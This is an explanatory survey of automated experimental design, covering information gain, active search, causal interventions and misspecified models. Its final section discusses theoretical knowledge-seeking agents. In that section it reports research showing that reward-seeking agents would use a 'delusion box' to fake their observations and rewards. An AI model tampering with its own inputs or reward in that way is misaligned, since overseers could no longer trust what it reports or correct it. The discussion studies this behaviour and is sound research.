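Suppose a chemist has 11 tests left and many unrelated molecules, each with a 30% chance of being a hit. Another molecule, Q, has a 10% chance, but it has ten close relatives. Each relative has a 90% chance of being a hit if Q is one, and a 1% chance if Q isn't. An unrelated molecule scores 0.3 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.3. Q scores 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the chemist should test Q first. With only four tests left, Q would score 1.18 and an unrelated molecule 1.2. ENS thus explores while enough tests remain to use the results, and becomes greedy near the end without a preset switching point.

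On existing datasets from drug discovery and materials science, ENS typically found significantly more hits than earlier methods. However, Jiang and colleagues prove that neither ENS nor any other algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee any fixed share of the best policy's hits on every problem. They construct problems in which a small set of candidates encodes the location of a large group of hits, and a fast algorithm is very unlikely to find that small set.

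They also show that laboratories can find fewer hits by testing in batches. Drug screens often process 96 or more compounds at a time, so one compound's result can't guide the choice of others in the same batch. In the worst problems, the best one-at-a-time policy finds more hits than the best batch policy by a factor that grows in proportion to the batch size. Laboratories may still prefer batches because they save a lot of time.

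ENS becomes slow when there are millions of candidates. In *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024) trained a small neural network to copy ENS's choices on artificial problems, each with a budget of 100 tests. They then used the network to search real datasets, the largest with 6.7 million candidates. The network found slightly fewer hits than ENS but chose candidates much faster, and it did better than other fast methods.

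### What planning changes

A greedy rule chooses the experiment whose result should reveal the most, while a planning policy considers what the whole remaining sequence should reveal, including experiments it will choose later. This changes the training signal but doesn't settle whether the policy is an agent. The policy is usually trained in a simulator, where its rewards come from simulated results, so it can only be as good as the simulator. For example, it could learn to rely on a calibration step that works in the simulator but not in the real laboratory.

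The experiment generator that Bengio and colleagues propose for the Scientist AI is greedy, because it favours experiments that have a high information gain on their own. It would never propose the calibration run as a standalone experiment. But its users could define a design as a short procedure, such as "sequence the bacteria, then grow them with the compound", which would score 1 bit. Ordinary code could then compare the procedures without a trained policy.

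This works only for short procedures, since 1,000 possible experiments make a million ordered pairs. Unlike a policy, a fixed procedure also can't change its later steps in response to earlier results. For many laboratories, a list of known preparatory steps written by the people who use the equipment might provide much of the benefit.

The studies with measured gains don't show how large the benefit would be in a working laboratory. Foster and colleagues simulated all their experiments and used the same models to train and test the policy. The active search studies replayed existing datasets, which leave out failed experiments. In a real laboratory, a failed calibration run could ruin every experiment that depends on it. Planning would save little where each experiment is informative by itself and each additional result adds less than the one before.

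## Choosing interventions to learn cause and effect

Some rival theories predict the same observations and differ only in what they predict would happen if a scientist intervened, that is, set a variable to a value instead of only observing it. A program needs an intervention to tell these theories apart, however well it plans its observations.

### Graphs that fit the same observations

A causal graph represents each variable as a point and draws an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose a biologist measures three genes in the bacterium, X, Y and Z. Each gene is on in half of the cells. X and Y match (both on or both off) in 90% of cells, and Y and Z match in 80%. Three graphs could explain this:

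- X → Y → Z, where X controls Y and Y controls Z
- Z → Y → X, the reverse
- X ← Y → Z, where Y controls both of the others

All three graphs give the same share of cells for every combination of gene states. For example, the share with every gene on is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. On each graph, X and Z match in 74% of cells, but they are unrelated among cells where Y is in the same state. Measuring more cells would therefore not help to choose between the graphs.

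Researchers call such a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class. Observations can still rule out graphs from other classes, assuming that the biologist has measured every common cause of the three genes and that no two effects happen to cancel out. For example, if X and Z both controlled Y (X → Y ← Z), then X and Z would be unrelated overall but related among cells where Y is in the same state. Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 classes.

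An intervention can distinguish between the three graphs because it overrides the usual causes of the variable it sets. If the biologist switches Y on in every cell, X no longer affects Y, but Y still affects whatever it normally controls.

| Graph | Effect of setting Y | Effect of setting X |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Z responds | Y and Z respond |
| Z → Y → X | X responds | Neither responds |
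| X ← Y → Z | X and Z respond | Neither responds |

If the graphs are equally probable, the biologist starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty. With enough cells, setting Y removes all of it. Setting X identifies the first graph if Y and Z respond. There is a 2/3 chance that they don't, which leaves the other two graphs equally probable and 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected information gain is therefore 1.585 − 2/3 = 0.918 bits. Setting Z also gives 0.918 bits, so picking one of the three genes at random gives 1.140 bits on average.

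The number of cells matters because the genes don't match perfectly. Switching on Y and looking at a single cell would give only about 0.20 bits, compared with 0.13 for X.

### How many experiments are enough

The biologist needs only one experiment here because observation has ruled out most of the 25 graphs. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments are enough to identify any graph of N variables. In their experiments, setting a variable means giving it random values independent of everything else.

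If each experiment sets one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough. In the worst case, no strategy works with fewer, even one that adapts to earlier results. If an experiment can set any number of variables at once, log₂ N + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough.

An example with eight genes shows why the second number is so much smaller. Suppose the genes are labeled with the binary numbers from 000 to 111. The first experiment sets every gene whose first digit is 1, the second sets those whose second digit is 1, and the third sets those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of genes, some experiment sets one and leaves the other alone. That experiment shows whether the gene it sets directly affects the other. If it doesn't, either the effect runs the other way or the two genes have no direct link. A fourth run, which sets nothing, distinguishes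 these cases by showing which pairs have a direct link. Setting one gene at a time could take seven experiments.

The gap grows quickly. For 1,024 genes, the worst case is 1,023 experiments with one gene at a time and 11 with any number. A laboratory that can set up to 16 genes at once would need 191, from a third formula for at most k variables per experiment (where k is less than N/2):

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k

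These counts assume enough data to detect every dependence without error, and no feedback loops or hidden common causes. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that, with hidden common causes, N experiments on single variables would be enough, or 2 log₂ N experiments on many variables at once. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) describes later work that sets bounds for this harder case.

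Setting several variables at once also helps when a laboratory lacks the resources to identify the whole graph. Sussex, Krause and Uhler (2021), in *Near-Optimal Multi-Perturbation Experimental Design for Causal Structure Learning*, developed algorithms for choosing a batch of such experiments within a budget. Their batches did better than random interventions and better than algorithms that set one variable at a time. A scientist with only two candidate models just needs an intervention for which they predict different results. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a search for the one that requires the fewest resources.

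### One round of a Bayesian method

*Interventions, Where and How?* (Tigas, Annadani and colleagues, 2022) describes CBED, a method that uses what the scientist already believes to choose both which variable to set and what value to give it. A fixed list of experiments does not take those beliefs into account.

The program starts each round by sampling models from an approximate posterior. Each model consists of a graph and equations for how strongly each variable affects the next. Suppose the program draws ten models for the three genes, of which four have the graph X → Y → Z, three have Z → Y → X, and three have Y controlling both X and Z.

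To simulate each possible intervention, the program then removes the arrows into the chosen variable, sets that variable to the chosen value and generates outcomes from every model. It scores the intervention by its expected information gain. With many simulated cells and a clear effect, setting Y would score 1.571 bits, setting X 0.971 and setting Z 0.881.

The value at which a gene is held matters because holding Y at its usual level might barely change the average levels of X and Z on any of the graphs. For each gene, the program scores a few values, using Bayesian optimisation to decide which to try next. It then picks the gene and value with the highest score, here Y at some unusual level. The laboratory runs the experiment, and the program adds the result to the data and draws a new sample of models.

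CBED can also choose a batch of interventions. In a timing test, building the batch greedily, one intervention at a time, took 285 seconds. Drawing the batch at random, with higher-scoring interventions more likely to be picked, took 24 seconds and worked about as well.

### Comparisons with random choice

Tigas and colleagues tested CBED on simulated networks of 50 variables, repeating each test 100 times. It recovered the networks significantly better than random choice did. Searching for the best value for each chosen variable worked better than setting them all to zero. Copying values from the existing data did worse still, perhaps because the models already made similar predictions at common values.

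The advantage was less consistent on DREAM, a set of simulated gene networks based on real ones. The experiments were gene knockouts, so the intervention value was always zero. Random choice remained competitive, although CBED was significantly better on two networks based on the bacterium *E. coli*. Each test had only six repetitions. In *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning*, Cho, Berger and Peng (2016) found that an earlier Bayesian method generally recovered DREAM networks faster than random choice.

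*Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (Zhang, Dong and Huan, 2025) tests a newer method that plans the whole sequence of interventions. On simulated networks of 30 variables over 15 rounds, the method beat both random choice and a version of CBED. Its F1 score reached about 0.75 on one type of network, where 1 would mean it found every arrow and added no false ones.

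Zhang and colleagues also show that learning the whole network can waste experiments. In a network of six variables, they wanted to know how setting the third would affect the fifth and sixth. A policy trained to learn about all the model's parameters concentrated on the first and second variables. It learned more about the parameters than a policy trained to answer the question, but its answers were much worse.

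In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024) rewarded a policy for each increase in the number of correctly identified causal links. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) instead trained a policy to measure how strongly causes affect their effects. The policy aimed 99.8% of its interventions at the direct causes of variables with at least two direct causes. This is sensible because setting such a variable directly would cut off the influences that the scientist wants to measure.

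All these tests used simulated experiments, so they can't show how much a real laboratory would save.

### Tests on real gene perturbations

Interventions should help most in biology, where a single Perturb-seq study can alter hundreds of genes. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) built *CausalBench* to test this with two sets of about 163,000 human cells each. Researchers had suppressed 622 genes in one set and 383 in the other, one gene at a time, and had left about 11,000 cells in each set unaltered.

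Nobody knows the true gene networks, so the benchmark scores predicted networks by comparing them with databases of known interactions and with held-out experiments. If a network has an arrow from gene A to gene B, suppressing A should change B's activity.

Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that used only unaltered cells. For example, GIES, a version of the algorithm GES that can also use interventional data, did not outperform GES on either dataset. Most of the methods could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues had to split the genes into groups, which can hide common causes that lie in another group. Many of the methods also assume no feedback loops, which are common among genes.

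The result shows that a laboratory could pay for thousands of interventions and gain little from them if its software can't use the data. It is still a poor argument for skipping experiments, because interventions carry extra information in theory, and the benchmark itself relies on them to judge the networks.

A later benchmark, *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026), helps explain the failure. It began with simulated networks of ten genes and no measurement noise. Its score combines the share of predicted arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found, giving more weight to the first.

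| Method | Uses interventions | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | Yes | 0.92 |
| DCDI | Yes | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | Yes | 0.80 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | No | 0.53 |

Here the interventions clearly helped. But when Sprengel and Velten simulated 40 genes with realistic noise, the sophisticated methods lost much of their accuracy and Mean Difference did best. Mean Difference measures how much a gene's average activity changes when another gene is suppressed, so it can't tell direct effects from indirect ones.

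Mean Difference also tended to score highest on real data from melanoma cells. That comparison probably makes it look better than it is, because some of the scores are higher for networks that match the same changes in activity that Mean Difference measures. The methods also produced very different networks, and with all 221 genes included, no two networks shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows.

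### Predicting experiments instead of running them

A model that accurately predicted the results of gene perturbations could save a laboratory a lot of money. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models that might do this. Five were foundation models, which researchers train on data from large collections of cells and then adapt to a particular task.

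One test used experiments that had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the individual genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The simplest baseline combined the effects of activating each gene alone. If activating gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and activating gene B triples it, the baseline predicts that activating both will multiply it by six. All the deep learning models made substantially larger errors than this baseline.

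Biologists test alterations in pairs partly to find cases where the two effects don't simply combine. The full data contained 5,035 such cases, about 4% of the possible total. None of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicted no change from unaltered cells.

In another test, the models had to predict the effects of suppressing genes that were absent from their training experiments. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average result of past perturbations. The most accurate method was a linear model trained on a separate set of perturbation experiments. Training on large collections of unaltered cells helped only slightly.

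Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cell lines that may not represent healthy tissue, but other comparisons found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report a simple baseline that outperforms leading deep learning models, and *Systema* found that simple averages do about as well as established models across ten datasets. However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and describes the question as unsettled.

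These models' predictions may help a laboratory decide which experiments to run first, as AssayFormer's did in the Genentech comparison, but for now the laboratory should not use them in place of experiments.

### Whether understanding requires action

A system may need data from interventions to learn cause and effect, but it doesn't have to carry out those interventions itself. Some critics of the Scientist AI conflate the two when they argue that a system can't understand the world without acting on it, since correlations don't reveal causes.

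The critics are largely right that causal knowledge needs interventional data. Without such data, an honest predictor should give each of the three gene graphs a probability of 1/3, however many cells it has data on. The predictor can sometimes do better if it has other knowledge. Causes come before their effects, so if X always changed before Y and Y before Z, only X → Y → Z would remain. When scientists already know the graph, they can sometimes calculate an intervention's effect from observations alone, for example by comparing cases in which every common cause has the same value. But much of this knowledge comes from past interventions.

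The predictor can learn from interventions that others carry out. If Y was switched on and X did not respond, the result favours X → Y → Z by the same amount whether the predictor, a robot or a biologist in 1995 ran the experiment, because the likelihood depends only on what was done and what happened.

A conditional probability can describe the effect of an intervention, because the condition can be that someone intervened. This answers another objection from critics, that the Scientist AI would learn only associations because it learns conditional probabilities. If the three graphs are equally probable, the probability that X is on in a cell where Y happens to be on is 0.9. The probability that X is on in a cell where a biologist switched Y on is 0.77, because in one of the graphs switching Y on does not affect X. A predictor that averages over causal theories can compute both probabilities.

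Passive training can teach a system how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent to imitate records of an expert experimenting on simulated systems of five variables. The expert set each variable in turn, then used what it had learned to maximise one of them. In the training records, the fourth variable never affected the fifth. When the agent ran its own experiments on new systems in which the fourth variable did affect the fifth, it discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward.

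Lampinen and colleagues also found that the agent had to intervene on the new systems, not just observe them. It had learned a method from the records, but the records contained no information about how these particular systems worked.

Records of other people's experiments are therefore enough only if they include interventions that distinguish between the remaining theories. If biologists had only ever set X, and nothing responded, their records could not show whether Z controls Y or Y controls Z, however many there were. If they had also set Z, the records would be enough, even if nobody had ever set Y.

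The records must also correctly describe what the experimenters changed. Cho and colleagues analysed 7,466 human immune cells, some of which had received reagents that activate or inhibit particular proteins. Including the treated cells did not make the predicted network more accurate, probably because the reagents changed how active the proteins were, while the model assumed that they changed the amount of each protein. The Scientist AI's training data would need to preserve this kind of detail. It would also need to record how experimenters decided which cases to treat, because a drug can look harmful if doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients.

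Finally, the system in the records has to resemble the one being studied. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that predictions transferred from one cell line to another were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both.

Nobody can meet these conditions for a compound that has just been made. Someone has to run new experiments, but the predictor doesn't have to choose them. Eberhardt and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, a laboratory could identify any causal graph by working through a list of experiments fixed in advance. For 20,000 genes the list could be as short as 15 experiments, but each would set thousands of genes at once, which a cell would be unlikely to survive. If each experiment set only one gene, the list could have 19,999 entries. Choosing experiments in light of earlier results can make the list much shorter when the network is simpler than the worst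 case. A laboratory that relies on people to make those choices may work more slowly.

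## What happens when a wrong model chooses its own data

Choosing experiments based on earlier results can save a laboratory a lot of work. But the program that chooses them uses its current theories to score every option. If none of those theories matches the process that produces the data, the model is *misspecified*, and the program may keep choosing experiments that fail to reveal the mistake.

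### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a chemist wants to know how the output of a process, y, depends on a setting, x, which ranges from −1 to 1. The program assumes a straight line, y = a + bx, and each measurement has a typical error of 0.1. The true relationship is y = x².

If errors follow a bell curve, the expected information gain (EIG) from one measurement at x is:

EIG = ½ log₂(1 + V(x) / σ²)

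Here σ is the typical error, and V(x) is the program's uncertainty about the height of the line at x, expressed as a variance:

V(x) = Var(a) + 2x × Cov(a, b) + x² × Var(b)

The graph of V(x) is a parabola that opens upwards, so its highest point on any interval is at one of the ends. The program therefore measures only at −1 and 1. Rainforth and colleagues point out that this happens whatever prior the program starts with.

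The true value at both ends is 1. After 50 measurements at each end, the program has fitted a nearly flat line at 1, and the readings scatter around it by about 0.1, as the model predicts. At x = 0, the program forecasts a value of 1 with a standard error of 0.01, but the true value is 0, so the forecast is off by 100 standard errors. Another 9,900 measurements at the ends would shrink the standard error to 0.001, but the forecast would still be off by about 1.

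A single measurement at 0 would expose the mistake. But the program gives it a score of only 0.007 bits, compared with 0.014 for another measurement at an end, because its forecast at 0 already looks precise. No reading can change this ranking, since V(x) depends on where the program has measured and not on what it found. The program could therefore list all its measurements before making the first one.

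A list of theories can fail in the same way. In the bacterium example, suppose the compound damages the cell's DNA, but the list includes only blocking the enzyme (theory A) and making holes in the membrane (theory B). The program tests the strain with extra enzyme, and the strain fails to grow because the enzyme doesn't protect DNA. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of theory B by nine, so after three failures its probability is 99.9%. A strain that is unusually good at repairing DNA would survive the compound and refute both theories. But if its chance of survival is 5% under both theories, testing it scores 0 bits.

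The score counts only uncertainty within the model, and the program has no measure of whether the model is right. Adding the right theory to the list, even at a low probability, can fix this. If the chemist's program gave y = x² a probability of 1% after measuring the ends, a measurement at 0 would score about 0.09 bits, six times as much as one at an end.

The Scientist AI's prior should include a theory as short as y = x², although its trained networks could still overlook it.

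### Mistakes that nobody discovers

Economists have studied the same problem in people and firms. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a situation in which each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs about the other players. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but they can be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. For example, a shop owner who wrongly believes that a price cut would start a price war never cuts prices, and so never learns that the belief is wrong.

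The chemist's program has a similar problem. It measures only at the two ends, so its forecasts are correct there but its error at 0 goes undetected. Data collection is self-confirming when a wrong model leads to experiments whose results all fit that model.

A self-confirming equilibrium would end if the program had to measure at 0 and could fit a curve. But a program that can only fit straight lines would still be wrong. If it took a tenth of its measurements at 0 and the rest at the ends, its best line would be flat at 0.9. Every reading at 0 would contradict that forecast, but no other line would fit the data better.

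*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium that covers this case. Each player's strategy is optimal given their belief, and that belief is the closest to the truth among those the player considers possible. The closest belief is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log₂ [true probability / believed probability] over the outcomes that really occur. Situations that the player's strategy produces more often count for more, so a change of strategy can change which belief fits best. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

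One example is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each performance is independent of the last, so a very good one is usually followed by a worse one, and a very bad one by a better one. The instructor assumes that a student's level would stay the same without any comment, and so concludes that praise does harm and criticism helps. Watching more students would only strengthen this belief. If the instructor tossed a coin to decide between praise and criticism, the average change would be zero after both, and the instructor would correctly conclude that neither has any effect. The assumption about students would still be wrong, but choosing at random would stop it from distorting the comparison.

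### When adaptive choice did worse than random choice

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, used simulations to measure the harm from letting a wrong model choose its own data. The true relationship was a quadratic curve, and a program could take measurements at any point from 0 to 100. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, the program took 100 measurements, either where the expected information gain (EIG) was highest or at random points.

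When the program fitted a quadratic or cubic curve, choosing by EIG reduced its prediction errors faster than random choice, and both methods ended up about equally accurate. When it fitted a straight line, choosing by EIG gave worse predictions than random choice, even after all 100 measurements. This extra error, which researchers call *active learning bias*, was greater the further the best possible line was from the true curve.

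A simulated psychology experiment gave similar results. The program chose which gambles to offer a person to learn how they weigh risks, and it assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. Choosing gambles by EIG was faster than choosing them at random when the simulated person did follow that theory, but it gave systematically worse predictions when the person followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real decisions better.

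In the line-fitting task, the bias almost disappeared when the program assumed ten times as much measurement error as there really was. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues gave this second program the measurements that the original program had chosen. The bias was still almost gone, so the improvement came from vaguer forecasts, not from better experiments. But a program that assumes ten times the error needs 100 times as many measurements to reach the same stated precision.

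### What weights can and cannot correct

Part of the problem is that the program measures some settings too often and others too rarely. Suppose the chemist cares equally about x = −1, 0 and 1, and the program makes 45% of its measurements at each end and 10% at 0. Ordinary fitting gives a flat line at 0.9. The chemist can correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each reading by the share of measurements its setting should have had, divided by the share it got. Readings at 0 then count 3.33 times and readings at the ends 0.74 times, and the flat line falls to 0.67.

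That is the best a straight line can do for these three settings, but it is still wrong by 0.67 at x = 0. The weights remove the sampling bias, but the model is still misspecified. They would not help at all if the program had never measured at 0, because there would be no readings there to weight.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that correct the bias in the common case where a program picks items from a fixed pool without repeats. The weights fully remove the bias only if every remaining item has some chance of being picked. A program that always picks the highest-scoring item doesn't meet this condition, but a programmer can easily change it to pick at random some of the time.

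The weights improved predictions in linear regression. In an image-recognition neural network with about 80,000 parameters, they made no difference or made predictions slightly worse, probably because two errors had been cancelling out. Fitting the training data too closely makes a flexible network's errors look too small, while picking difficult cases through active learning makes them look too large. Farquhar and colleagues see a clearer benefit in using the weights to test a finished model, where this problem doesn't arise.

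If the model used for the analysis is right, a Bayesian can ignore how a program chose its data, even if the experiments were chosen using a wrong model, because the choice doesn't affect the likelihood. A chemist who fitted a quadratic curve to the readings from the two ends would not be misled, but would find that the readings left the value at 0 unknown.

### Habits in the chemistry laboratory

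Data are also biased when people choose the experiments. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied crystals of metal oxides that form around amines, a family of organic molecules. In a database of 5,010 such crystals, 70 of the 415 amines appeared in 79% of the crystals. Laboratory notebooks showed a similar pattern. Three students had run 557 reactions over three years, almost all at pH 8, the value in the first published recipe.

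To test whether popular amines work better, the researchers ran 548 reactions with 55 amines, choosing the acidity and quantities at random within sensible limits. Popularity did not predict success. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%).

They then trained models to predict which reactions would succeed, and tested them on 110 further reactions with new amines.

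| Training data | Reactions | Correct predictions | Successful reactions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by chemists | 467 | 69% | 46% |
| Chosen at random | 370 | 79% | 85% |

The comparison somewhat favours the random data, because the researchers also chose the conditions of the test reactions at random. In a more demanding follow-up, they looked for reactions that one model predicted would succeed and the other predicted would fail, and ran ten for each combination of amine and model that had any. For two amines, each model predicted some successes that the other did not, and the model trained on chemists' choices did better, with 16 successes out of 20 compared with 12. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted such successes, and at least one of the reactions tested for each amine worked. A laboratory guided by the other model would probably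 have missed those crystals.

Schrier and Norquist, two of the researchers, later stressed in *Rolling the dice again* that random choice is better than relying on human habits but is not the best possible method. The original study also covers one narrow type of chemistry. Still, it is a warning about any predictor that learns from published experiments, since chemists ran most of them to get a crystal rather than to map the conditions under which crystals form.

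### Remedies and their price

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, worked out where to measure when a straight line only approximates a curve. If random error were the only concern, the experimenter should measure as far out as possible. If the curve were the only concern, the measurements should lie at a typical distance of 0.58 from the centre. When random error and the curve contribute equally to the total error, the best distance is 0.62, and even when random error contributes four times as much, it is only 0.72. Box and Draper had expected the best distance in realistic cases to be nearer the middle of the two extremes. They suggest that an experimenter who has to ignore one of the two sources of error might do better to ignore random error.

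They also wanted the measurements to reveal a bad fit. The table compares four ways to make 100 measurements when the truth is y = x². The last column gives the number of measurements each way would need to find the slope as precisely as 100 measurements at the ends, if the truth were a straight line instead.

| Measurements | Fitted line | Do the readings reveal the curve? | Number needed if the truth is a line |
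|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | Flat at 1 | No | 100 |
| Half at −0.58, half at 0.58 | Flat at 0.33 | No | 300 |
| A third each at −0.71, 0 and 0.71 | Flat at 0.33 | Yes | 300 |
| 90 at the ends, 10 at random | Flat at about 0.93 | Yes | About 107 |

**Random control experiments** need few measurements here, because each one has an 84% chance of landing where the original line is wrong by more than 0.3, three times the typical error. Someone has to compare these readings with the forecasts, because adding them to the data would only lower the line from 1 to about 0.93. Random choice also needs no theory of what might be wrong, and ordinary code can do it. It would bring data collection closer to the neutrality that the safety argument for the Scientist AI assumes. But it works poorly when a theory fails only in rare conditions. Ten random experiments have about a 10% chance of finding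 a problem that appears in 1% of possible experiments.

**A discrepancy term** builds the possibility of error into the model. The chemist's program would fit a line plus an unknown departure from it that can vary between settings. Draper and Guttman explored an early version, which treats the departure as random, in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*. If the program allowed for a typical departure of 0.5 at x = 0, which measurements at the ends could not reveal, a measurement at 0 would score about 2.35 bits and rank first. This works only if the score counts information about the departure as well as the line. However, the program then needs more data before it can make confident forecasts between measurements. Sloman and colleagues add that flexible models often lack parameters that scientists can interpret.

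**Robust criteria** change both the score and how the program learns from results. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the problem as a game. The experimenter decides how to choose experiments, then an imagined opponent considers every process within a set distance of the model and picks as the true one whichever makes the experiments least informative. In the solution, the experimenter raises every likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = ½, each failure of the strain with extra enzyme multiplies the odds for theory B by three instead of nine. After three failures, theory B has a probability of 96% instead of 99.9%. The program is less overconfident, but when the model is right, it needs twice as many runs to reach the same certainty.

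In simulations, the best robust setting cut the typical error by about a third in a comparison of two groups, and by 4% in fitting a straight line. The line-fitting test was easy because the true relationship was a line and only the distribution of the errors differed from the model. In the chemist's problem, the robust score for one measurement is ½ log₂(1 + αV(x) / σ²). This is still highest at the ends, so the method would make the program less certain of its line without leading it to measure at 0. Using the robust score can also lead to odd experiments. In the two-group comparison, the most accurate setting assigned all 100 people to one group, so the experiment would have produced no data on the other.

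**Adversarial experiments** are attempts to refute the favoured theory. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that AI agents make them more necessary, because an agent can produce a convincing analysis for almost any claim. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. They asked one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none. Both agents used defensible methods. One reported a link (p = 0.0006, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so strong), and the other found no evidence of a link (p = 0.855). The demonstration was small, but it shows why more analysis of the same data can't replace a new experiment.

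An agent's new experiment may not test its hypothesis either. If the agent changes its method, dataset and a setting all at once, it cannot tell which change caused an improvement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether an agent's experiments test its hypotheses.

Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system in which agents design a series of tests that a false hypothesis should fail. POPPER converts each result into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false, and combines the e-values as it goes. A system that multiplies them and accepts a hypothesis only if the product reaches 20 will accept a false hypothesis at most 5% of the time, even if it chooses each test after seeing the earlier results. This guarantee holds only if the tests are relevant to the hypothesis. In one of POPPER's errors, an agent took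 a statistical link between DNA variants and a gene's activity in one type of immune cell as evidence for a false hypothesis. POPPER performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but so far its tests only analyse existing databases.

Laboratory runs used to try to refute all the theories on the list can't be used to compare them. If either theory A or theory B is right, testing the strain with better DNA repair won't help show which. A biologist who used one run in ten for such tests would need about 11% more runs in total to make the same number of comparisons. Ordinary code could find candidate tests by listing experiments that nobody has run and for which all the theories predict the same result with high confidence. Most of these would be uninteresting, such as doubling the dose, so someone or something still has to suggest how the favoured theory might fail.

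## Agents built to seek knowledge and the drives they acquire

In the methods described so far, people supply the rule that more information is better, and a program applies it to experiments people allow. A universal knowledge-seeking agent's only goal is to gain information, and it can take any action that brings more. It exists only as a mathematical model, but researchers have worked out a good deal about how it would behave.

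### An agent without a reward

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau's variant replaces the reward with the goal of exploring the world, so it needs no teacher.

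Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give this agent a simple utility:

utility = −ρ(history)

The history is everything the agent has done and observed, and ρ is the total prior probability of the environments that agree with it. The agent therefore tries to rule out as many environments as possible. Suppose eight environments are equally probable. Pressing button P turns on a green light in four of them and a red light in the other four, so ρ falls to 1/2 either way. Pressing button Q turns on the green light in seven and the red light in one, so ρ has a 7/8 chance of falling to 7/8 and a 1/8 chance of falling to 1/8. The average for Q is 0.78, so the agent presses P. The agent counts only what it will know after a set number of steps, so it would calibrate an instrument first if that helped.

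Seeking uncertain outcomes works if the same action always has the same result. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau admits that the 2011 agent could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Suppose each glance at the screen shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns. A glance then has 10 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for growing the strain with much more enzyme, so the agent would watch the screen.

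In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter solved this by making expected information gain the goal. Watching the screen then scores 0 bits, as does the earlier test in a dish that may lack the compound. *AIXIjs* (2017) shows the difference in a simulated grid with a source of noise beside the starting square. Two agents that sought uncertain outcomes stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the agent that sought information ignored it.

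The newer agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that a reward-seeking agent generally does not, because it learns only about the actions it takes. Learning about untaken actions would protect a laboratory from the self-confirming errors described earlier, but the proof that the newer agent does this assumes that the true environment is among those it considers. That assumption is plausible because the agent considers every computable environment, but this also makes the agent impossible to run exactly. A program could approximate its choices only by revising them indefinitely, with no way to tell when they were good enough.

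### Why it would not falsify its observations

Ring and Orseau asked what different agents would do with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach its sensors.

An agent that seeks reward would set the box to show the maximum reward. If it earned an average of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it would use the box by the time it was two-thirds sure that the box existed. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would fake the observations that meet the goal. An agent that scores points for correct predictions would make the box output something predictable, and so blind itself to the world. (Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep the Scientist AI's Predictor from gaining anything by such actions.)

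The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box. It wrote the box's program, so it already knows what the program will show, and watching takes time it could spend learning about the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent would not use the box consistently, though they call their reasoning an argument, not a proof.

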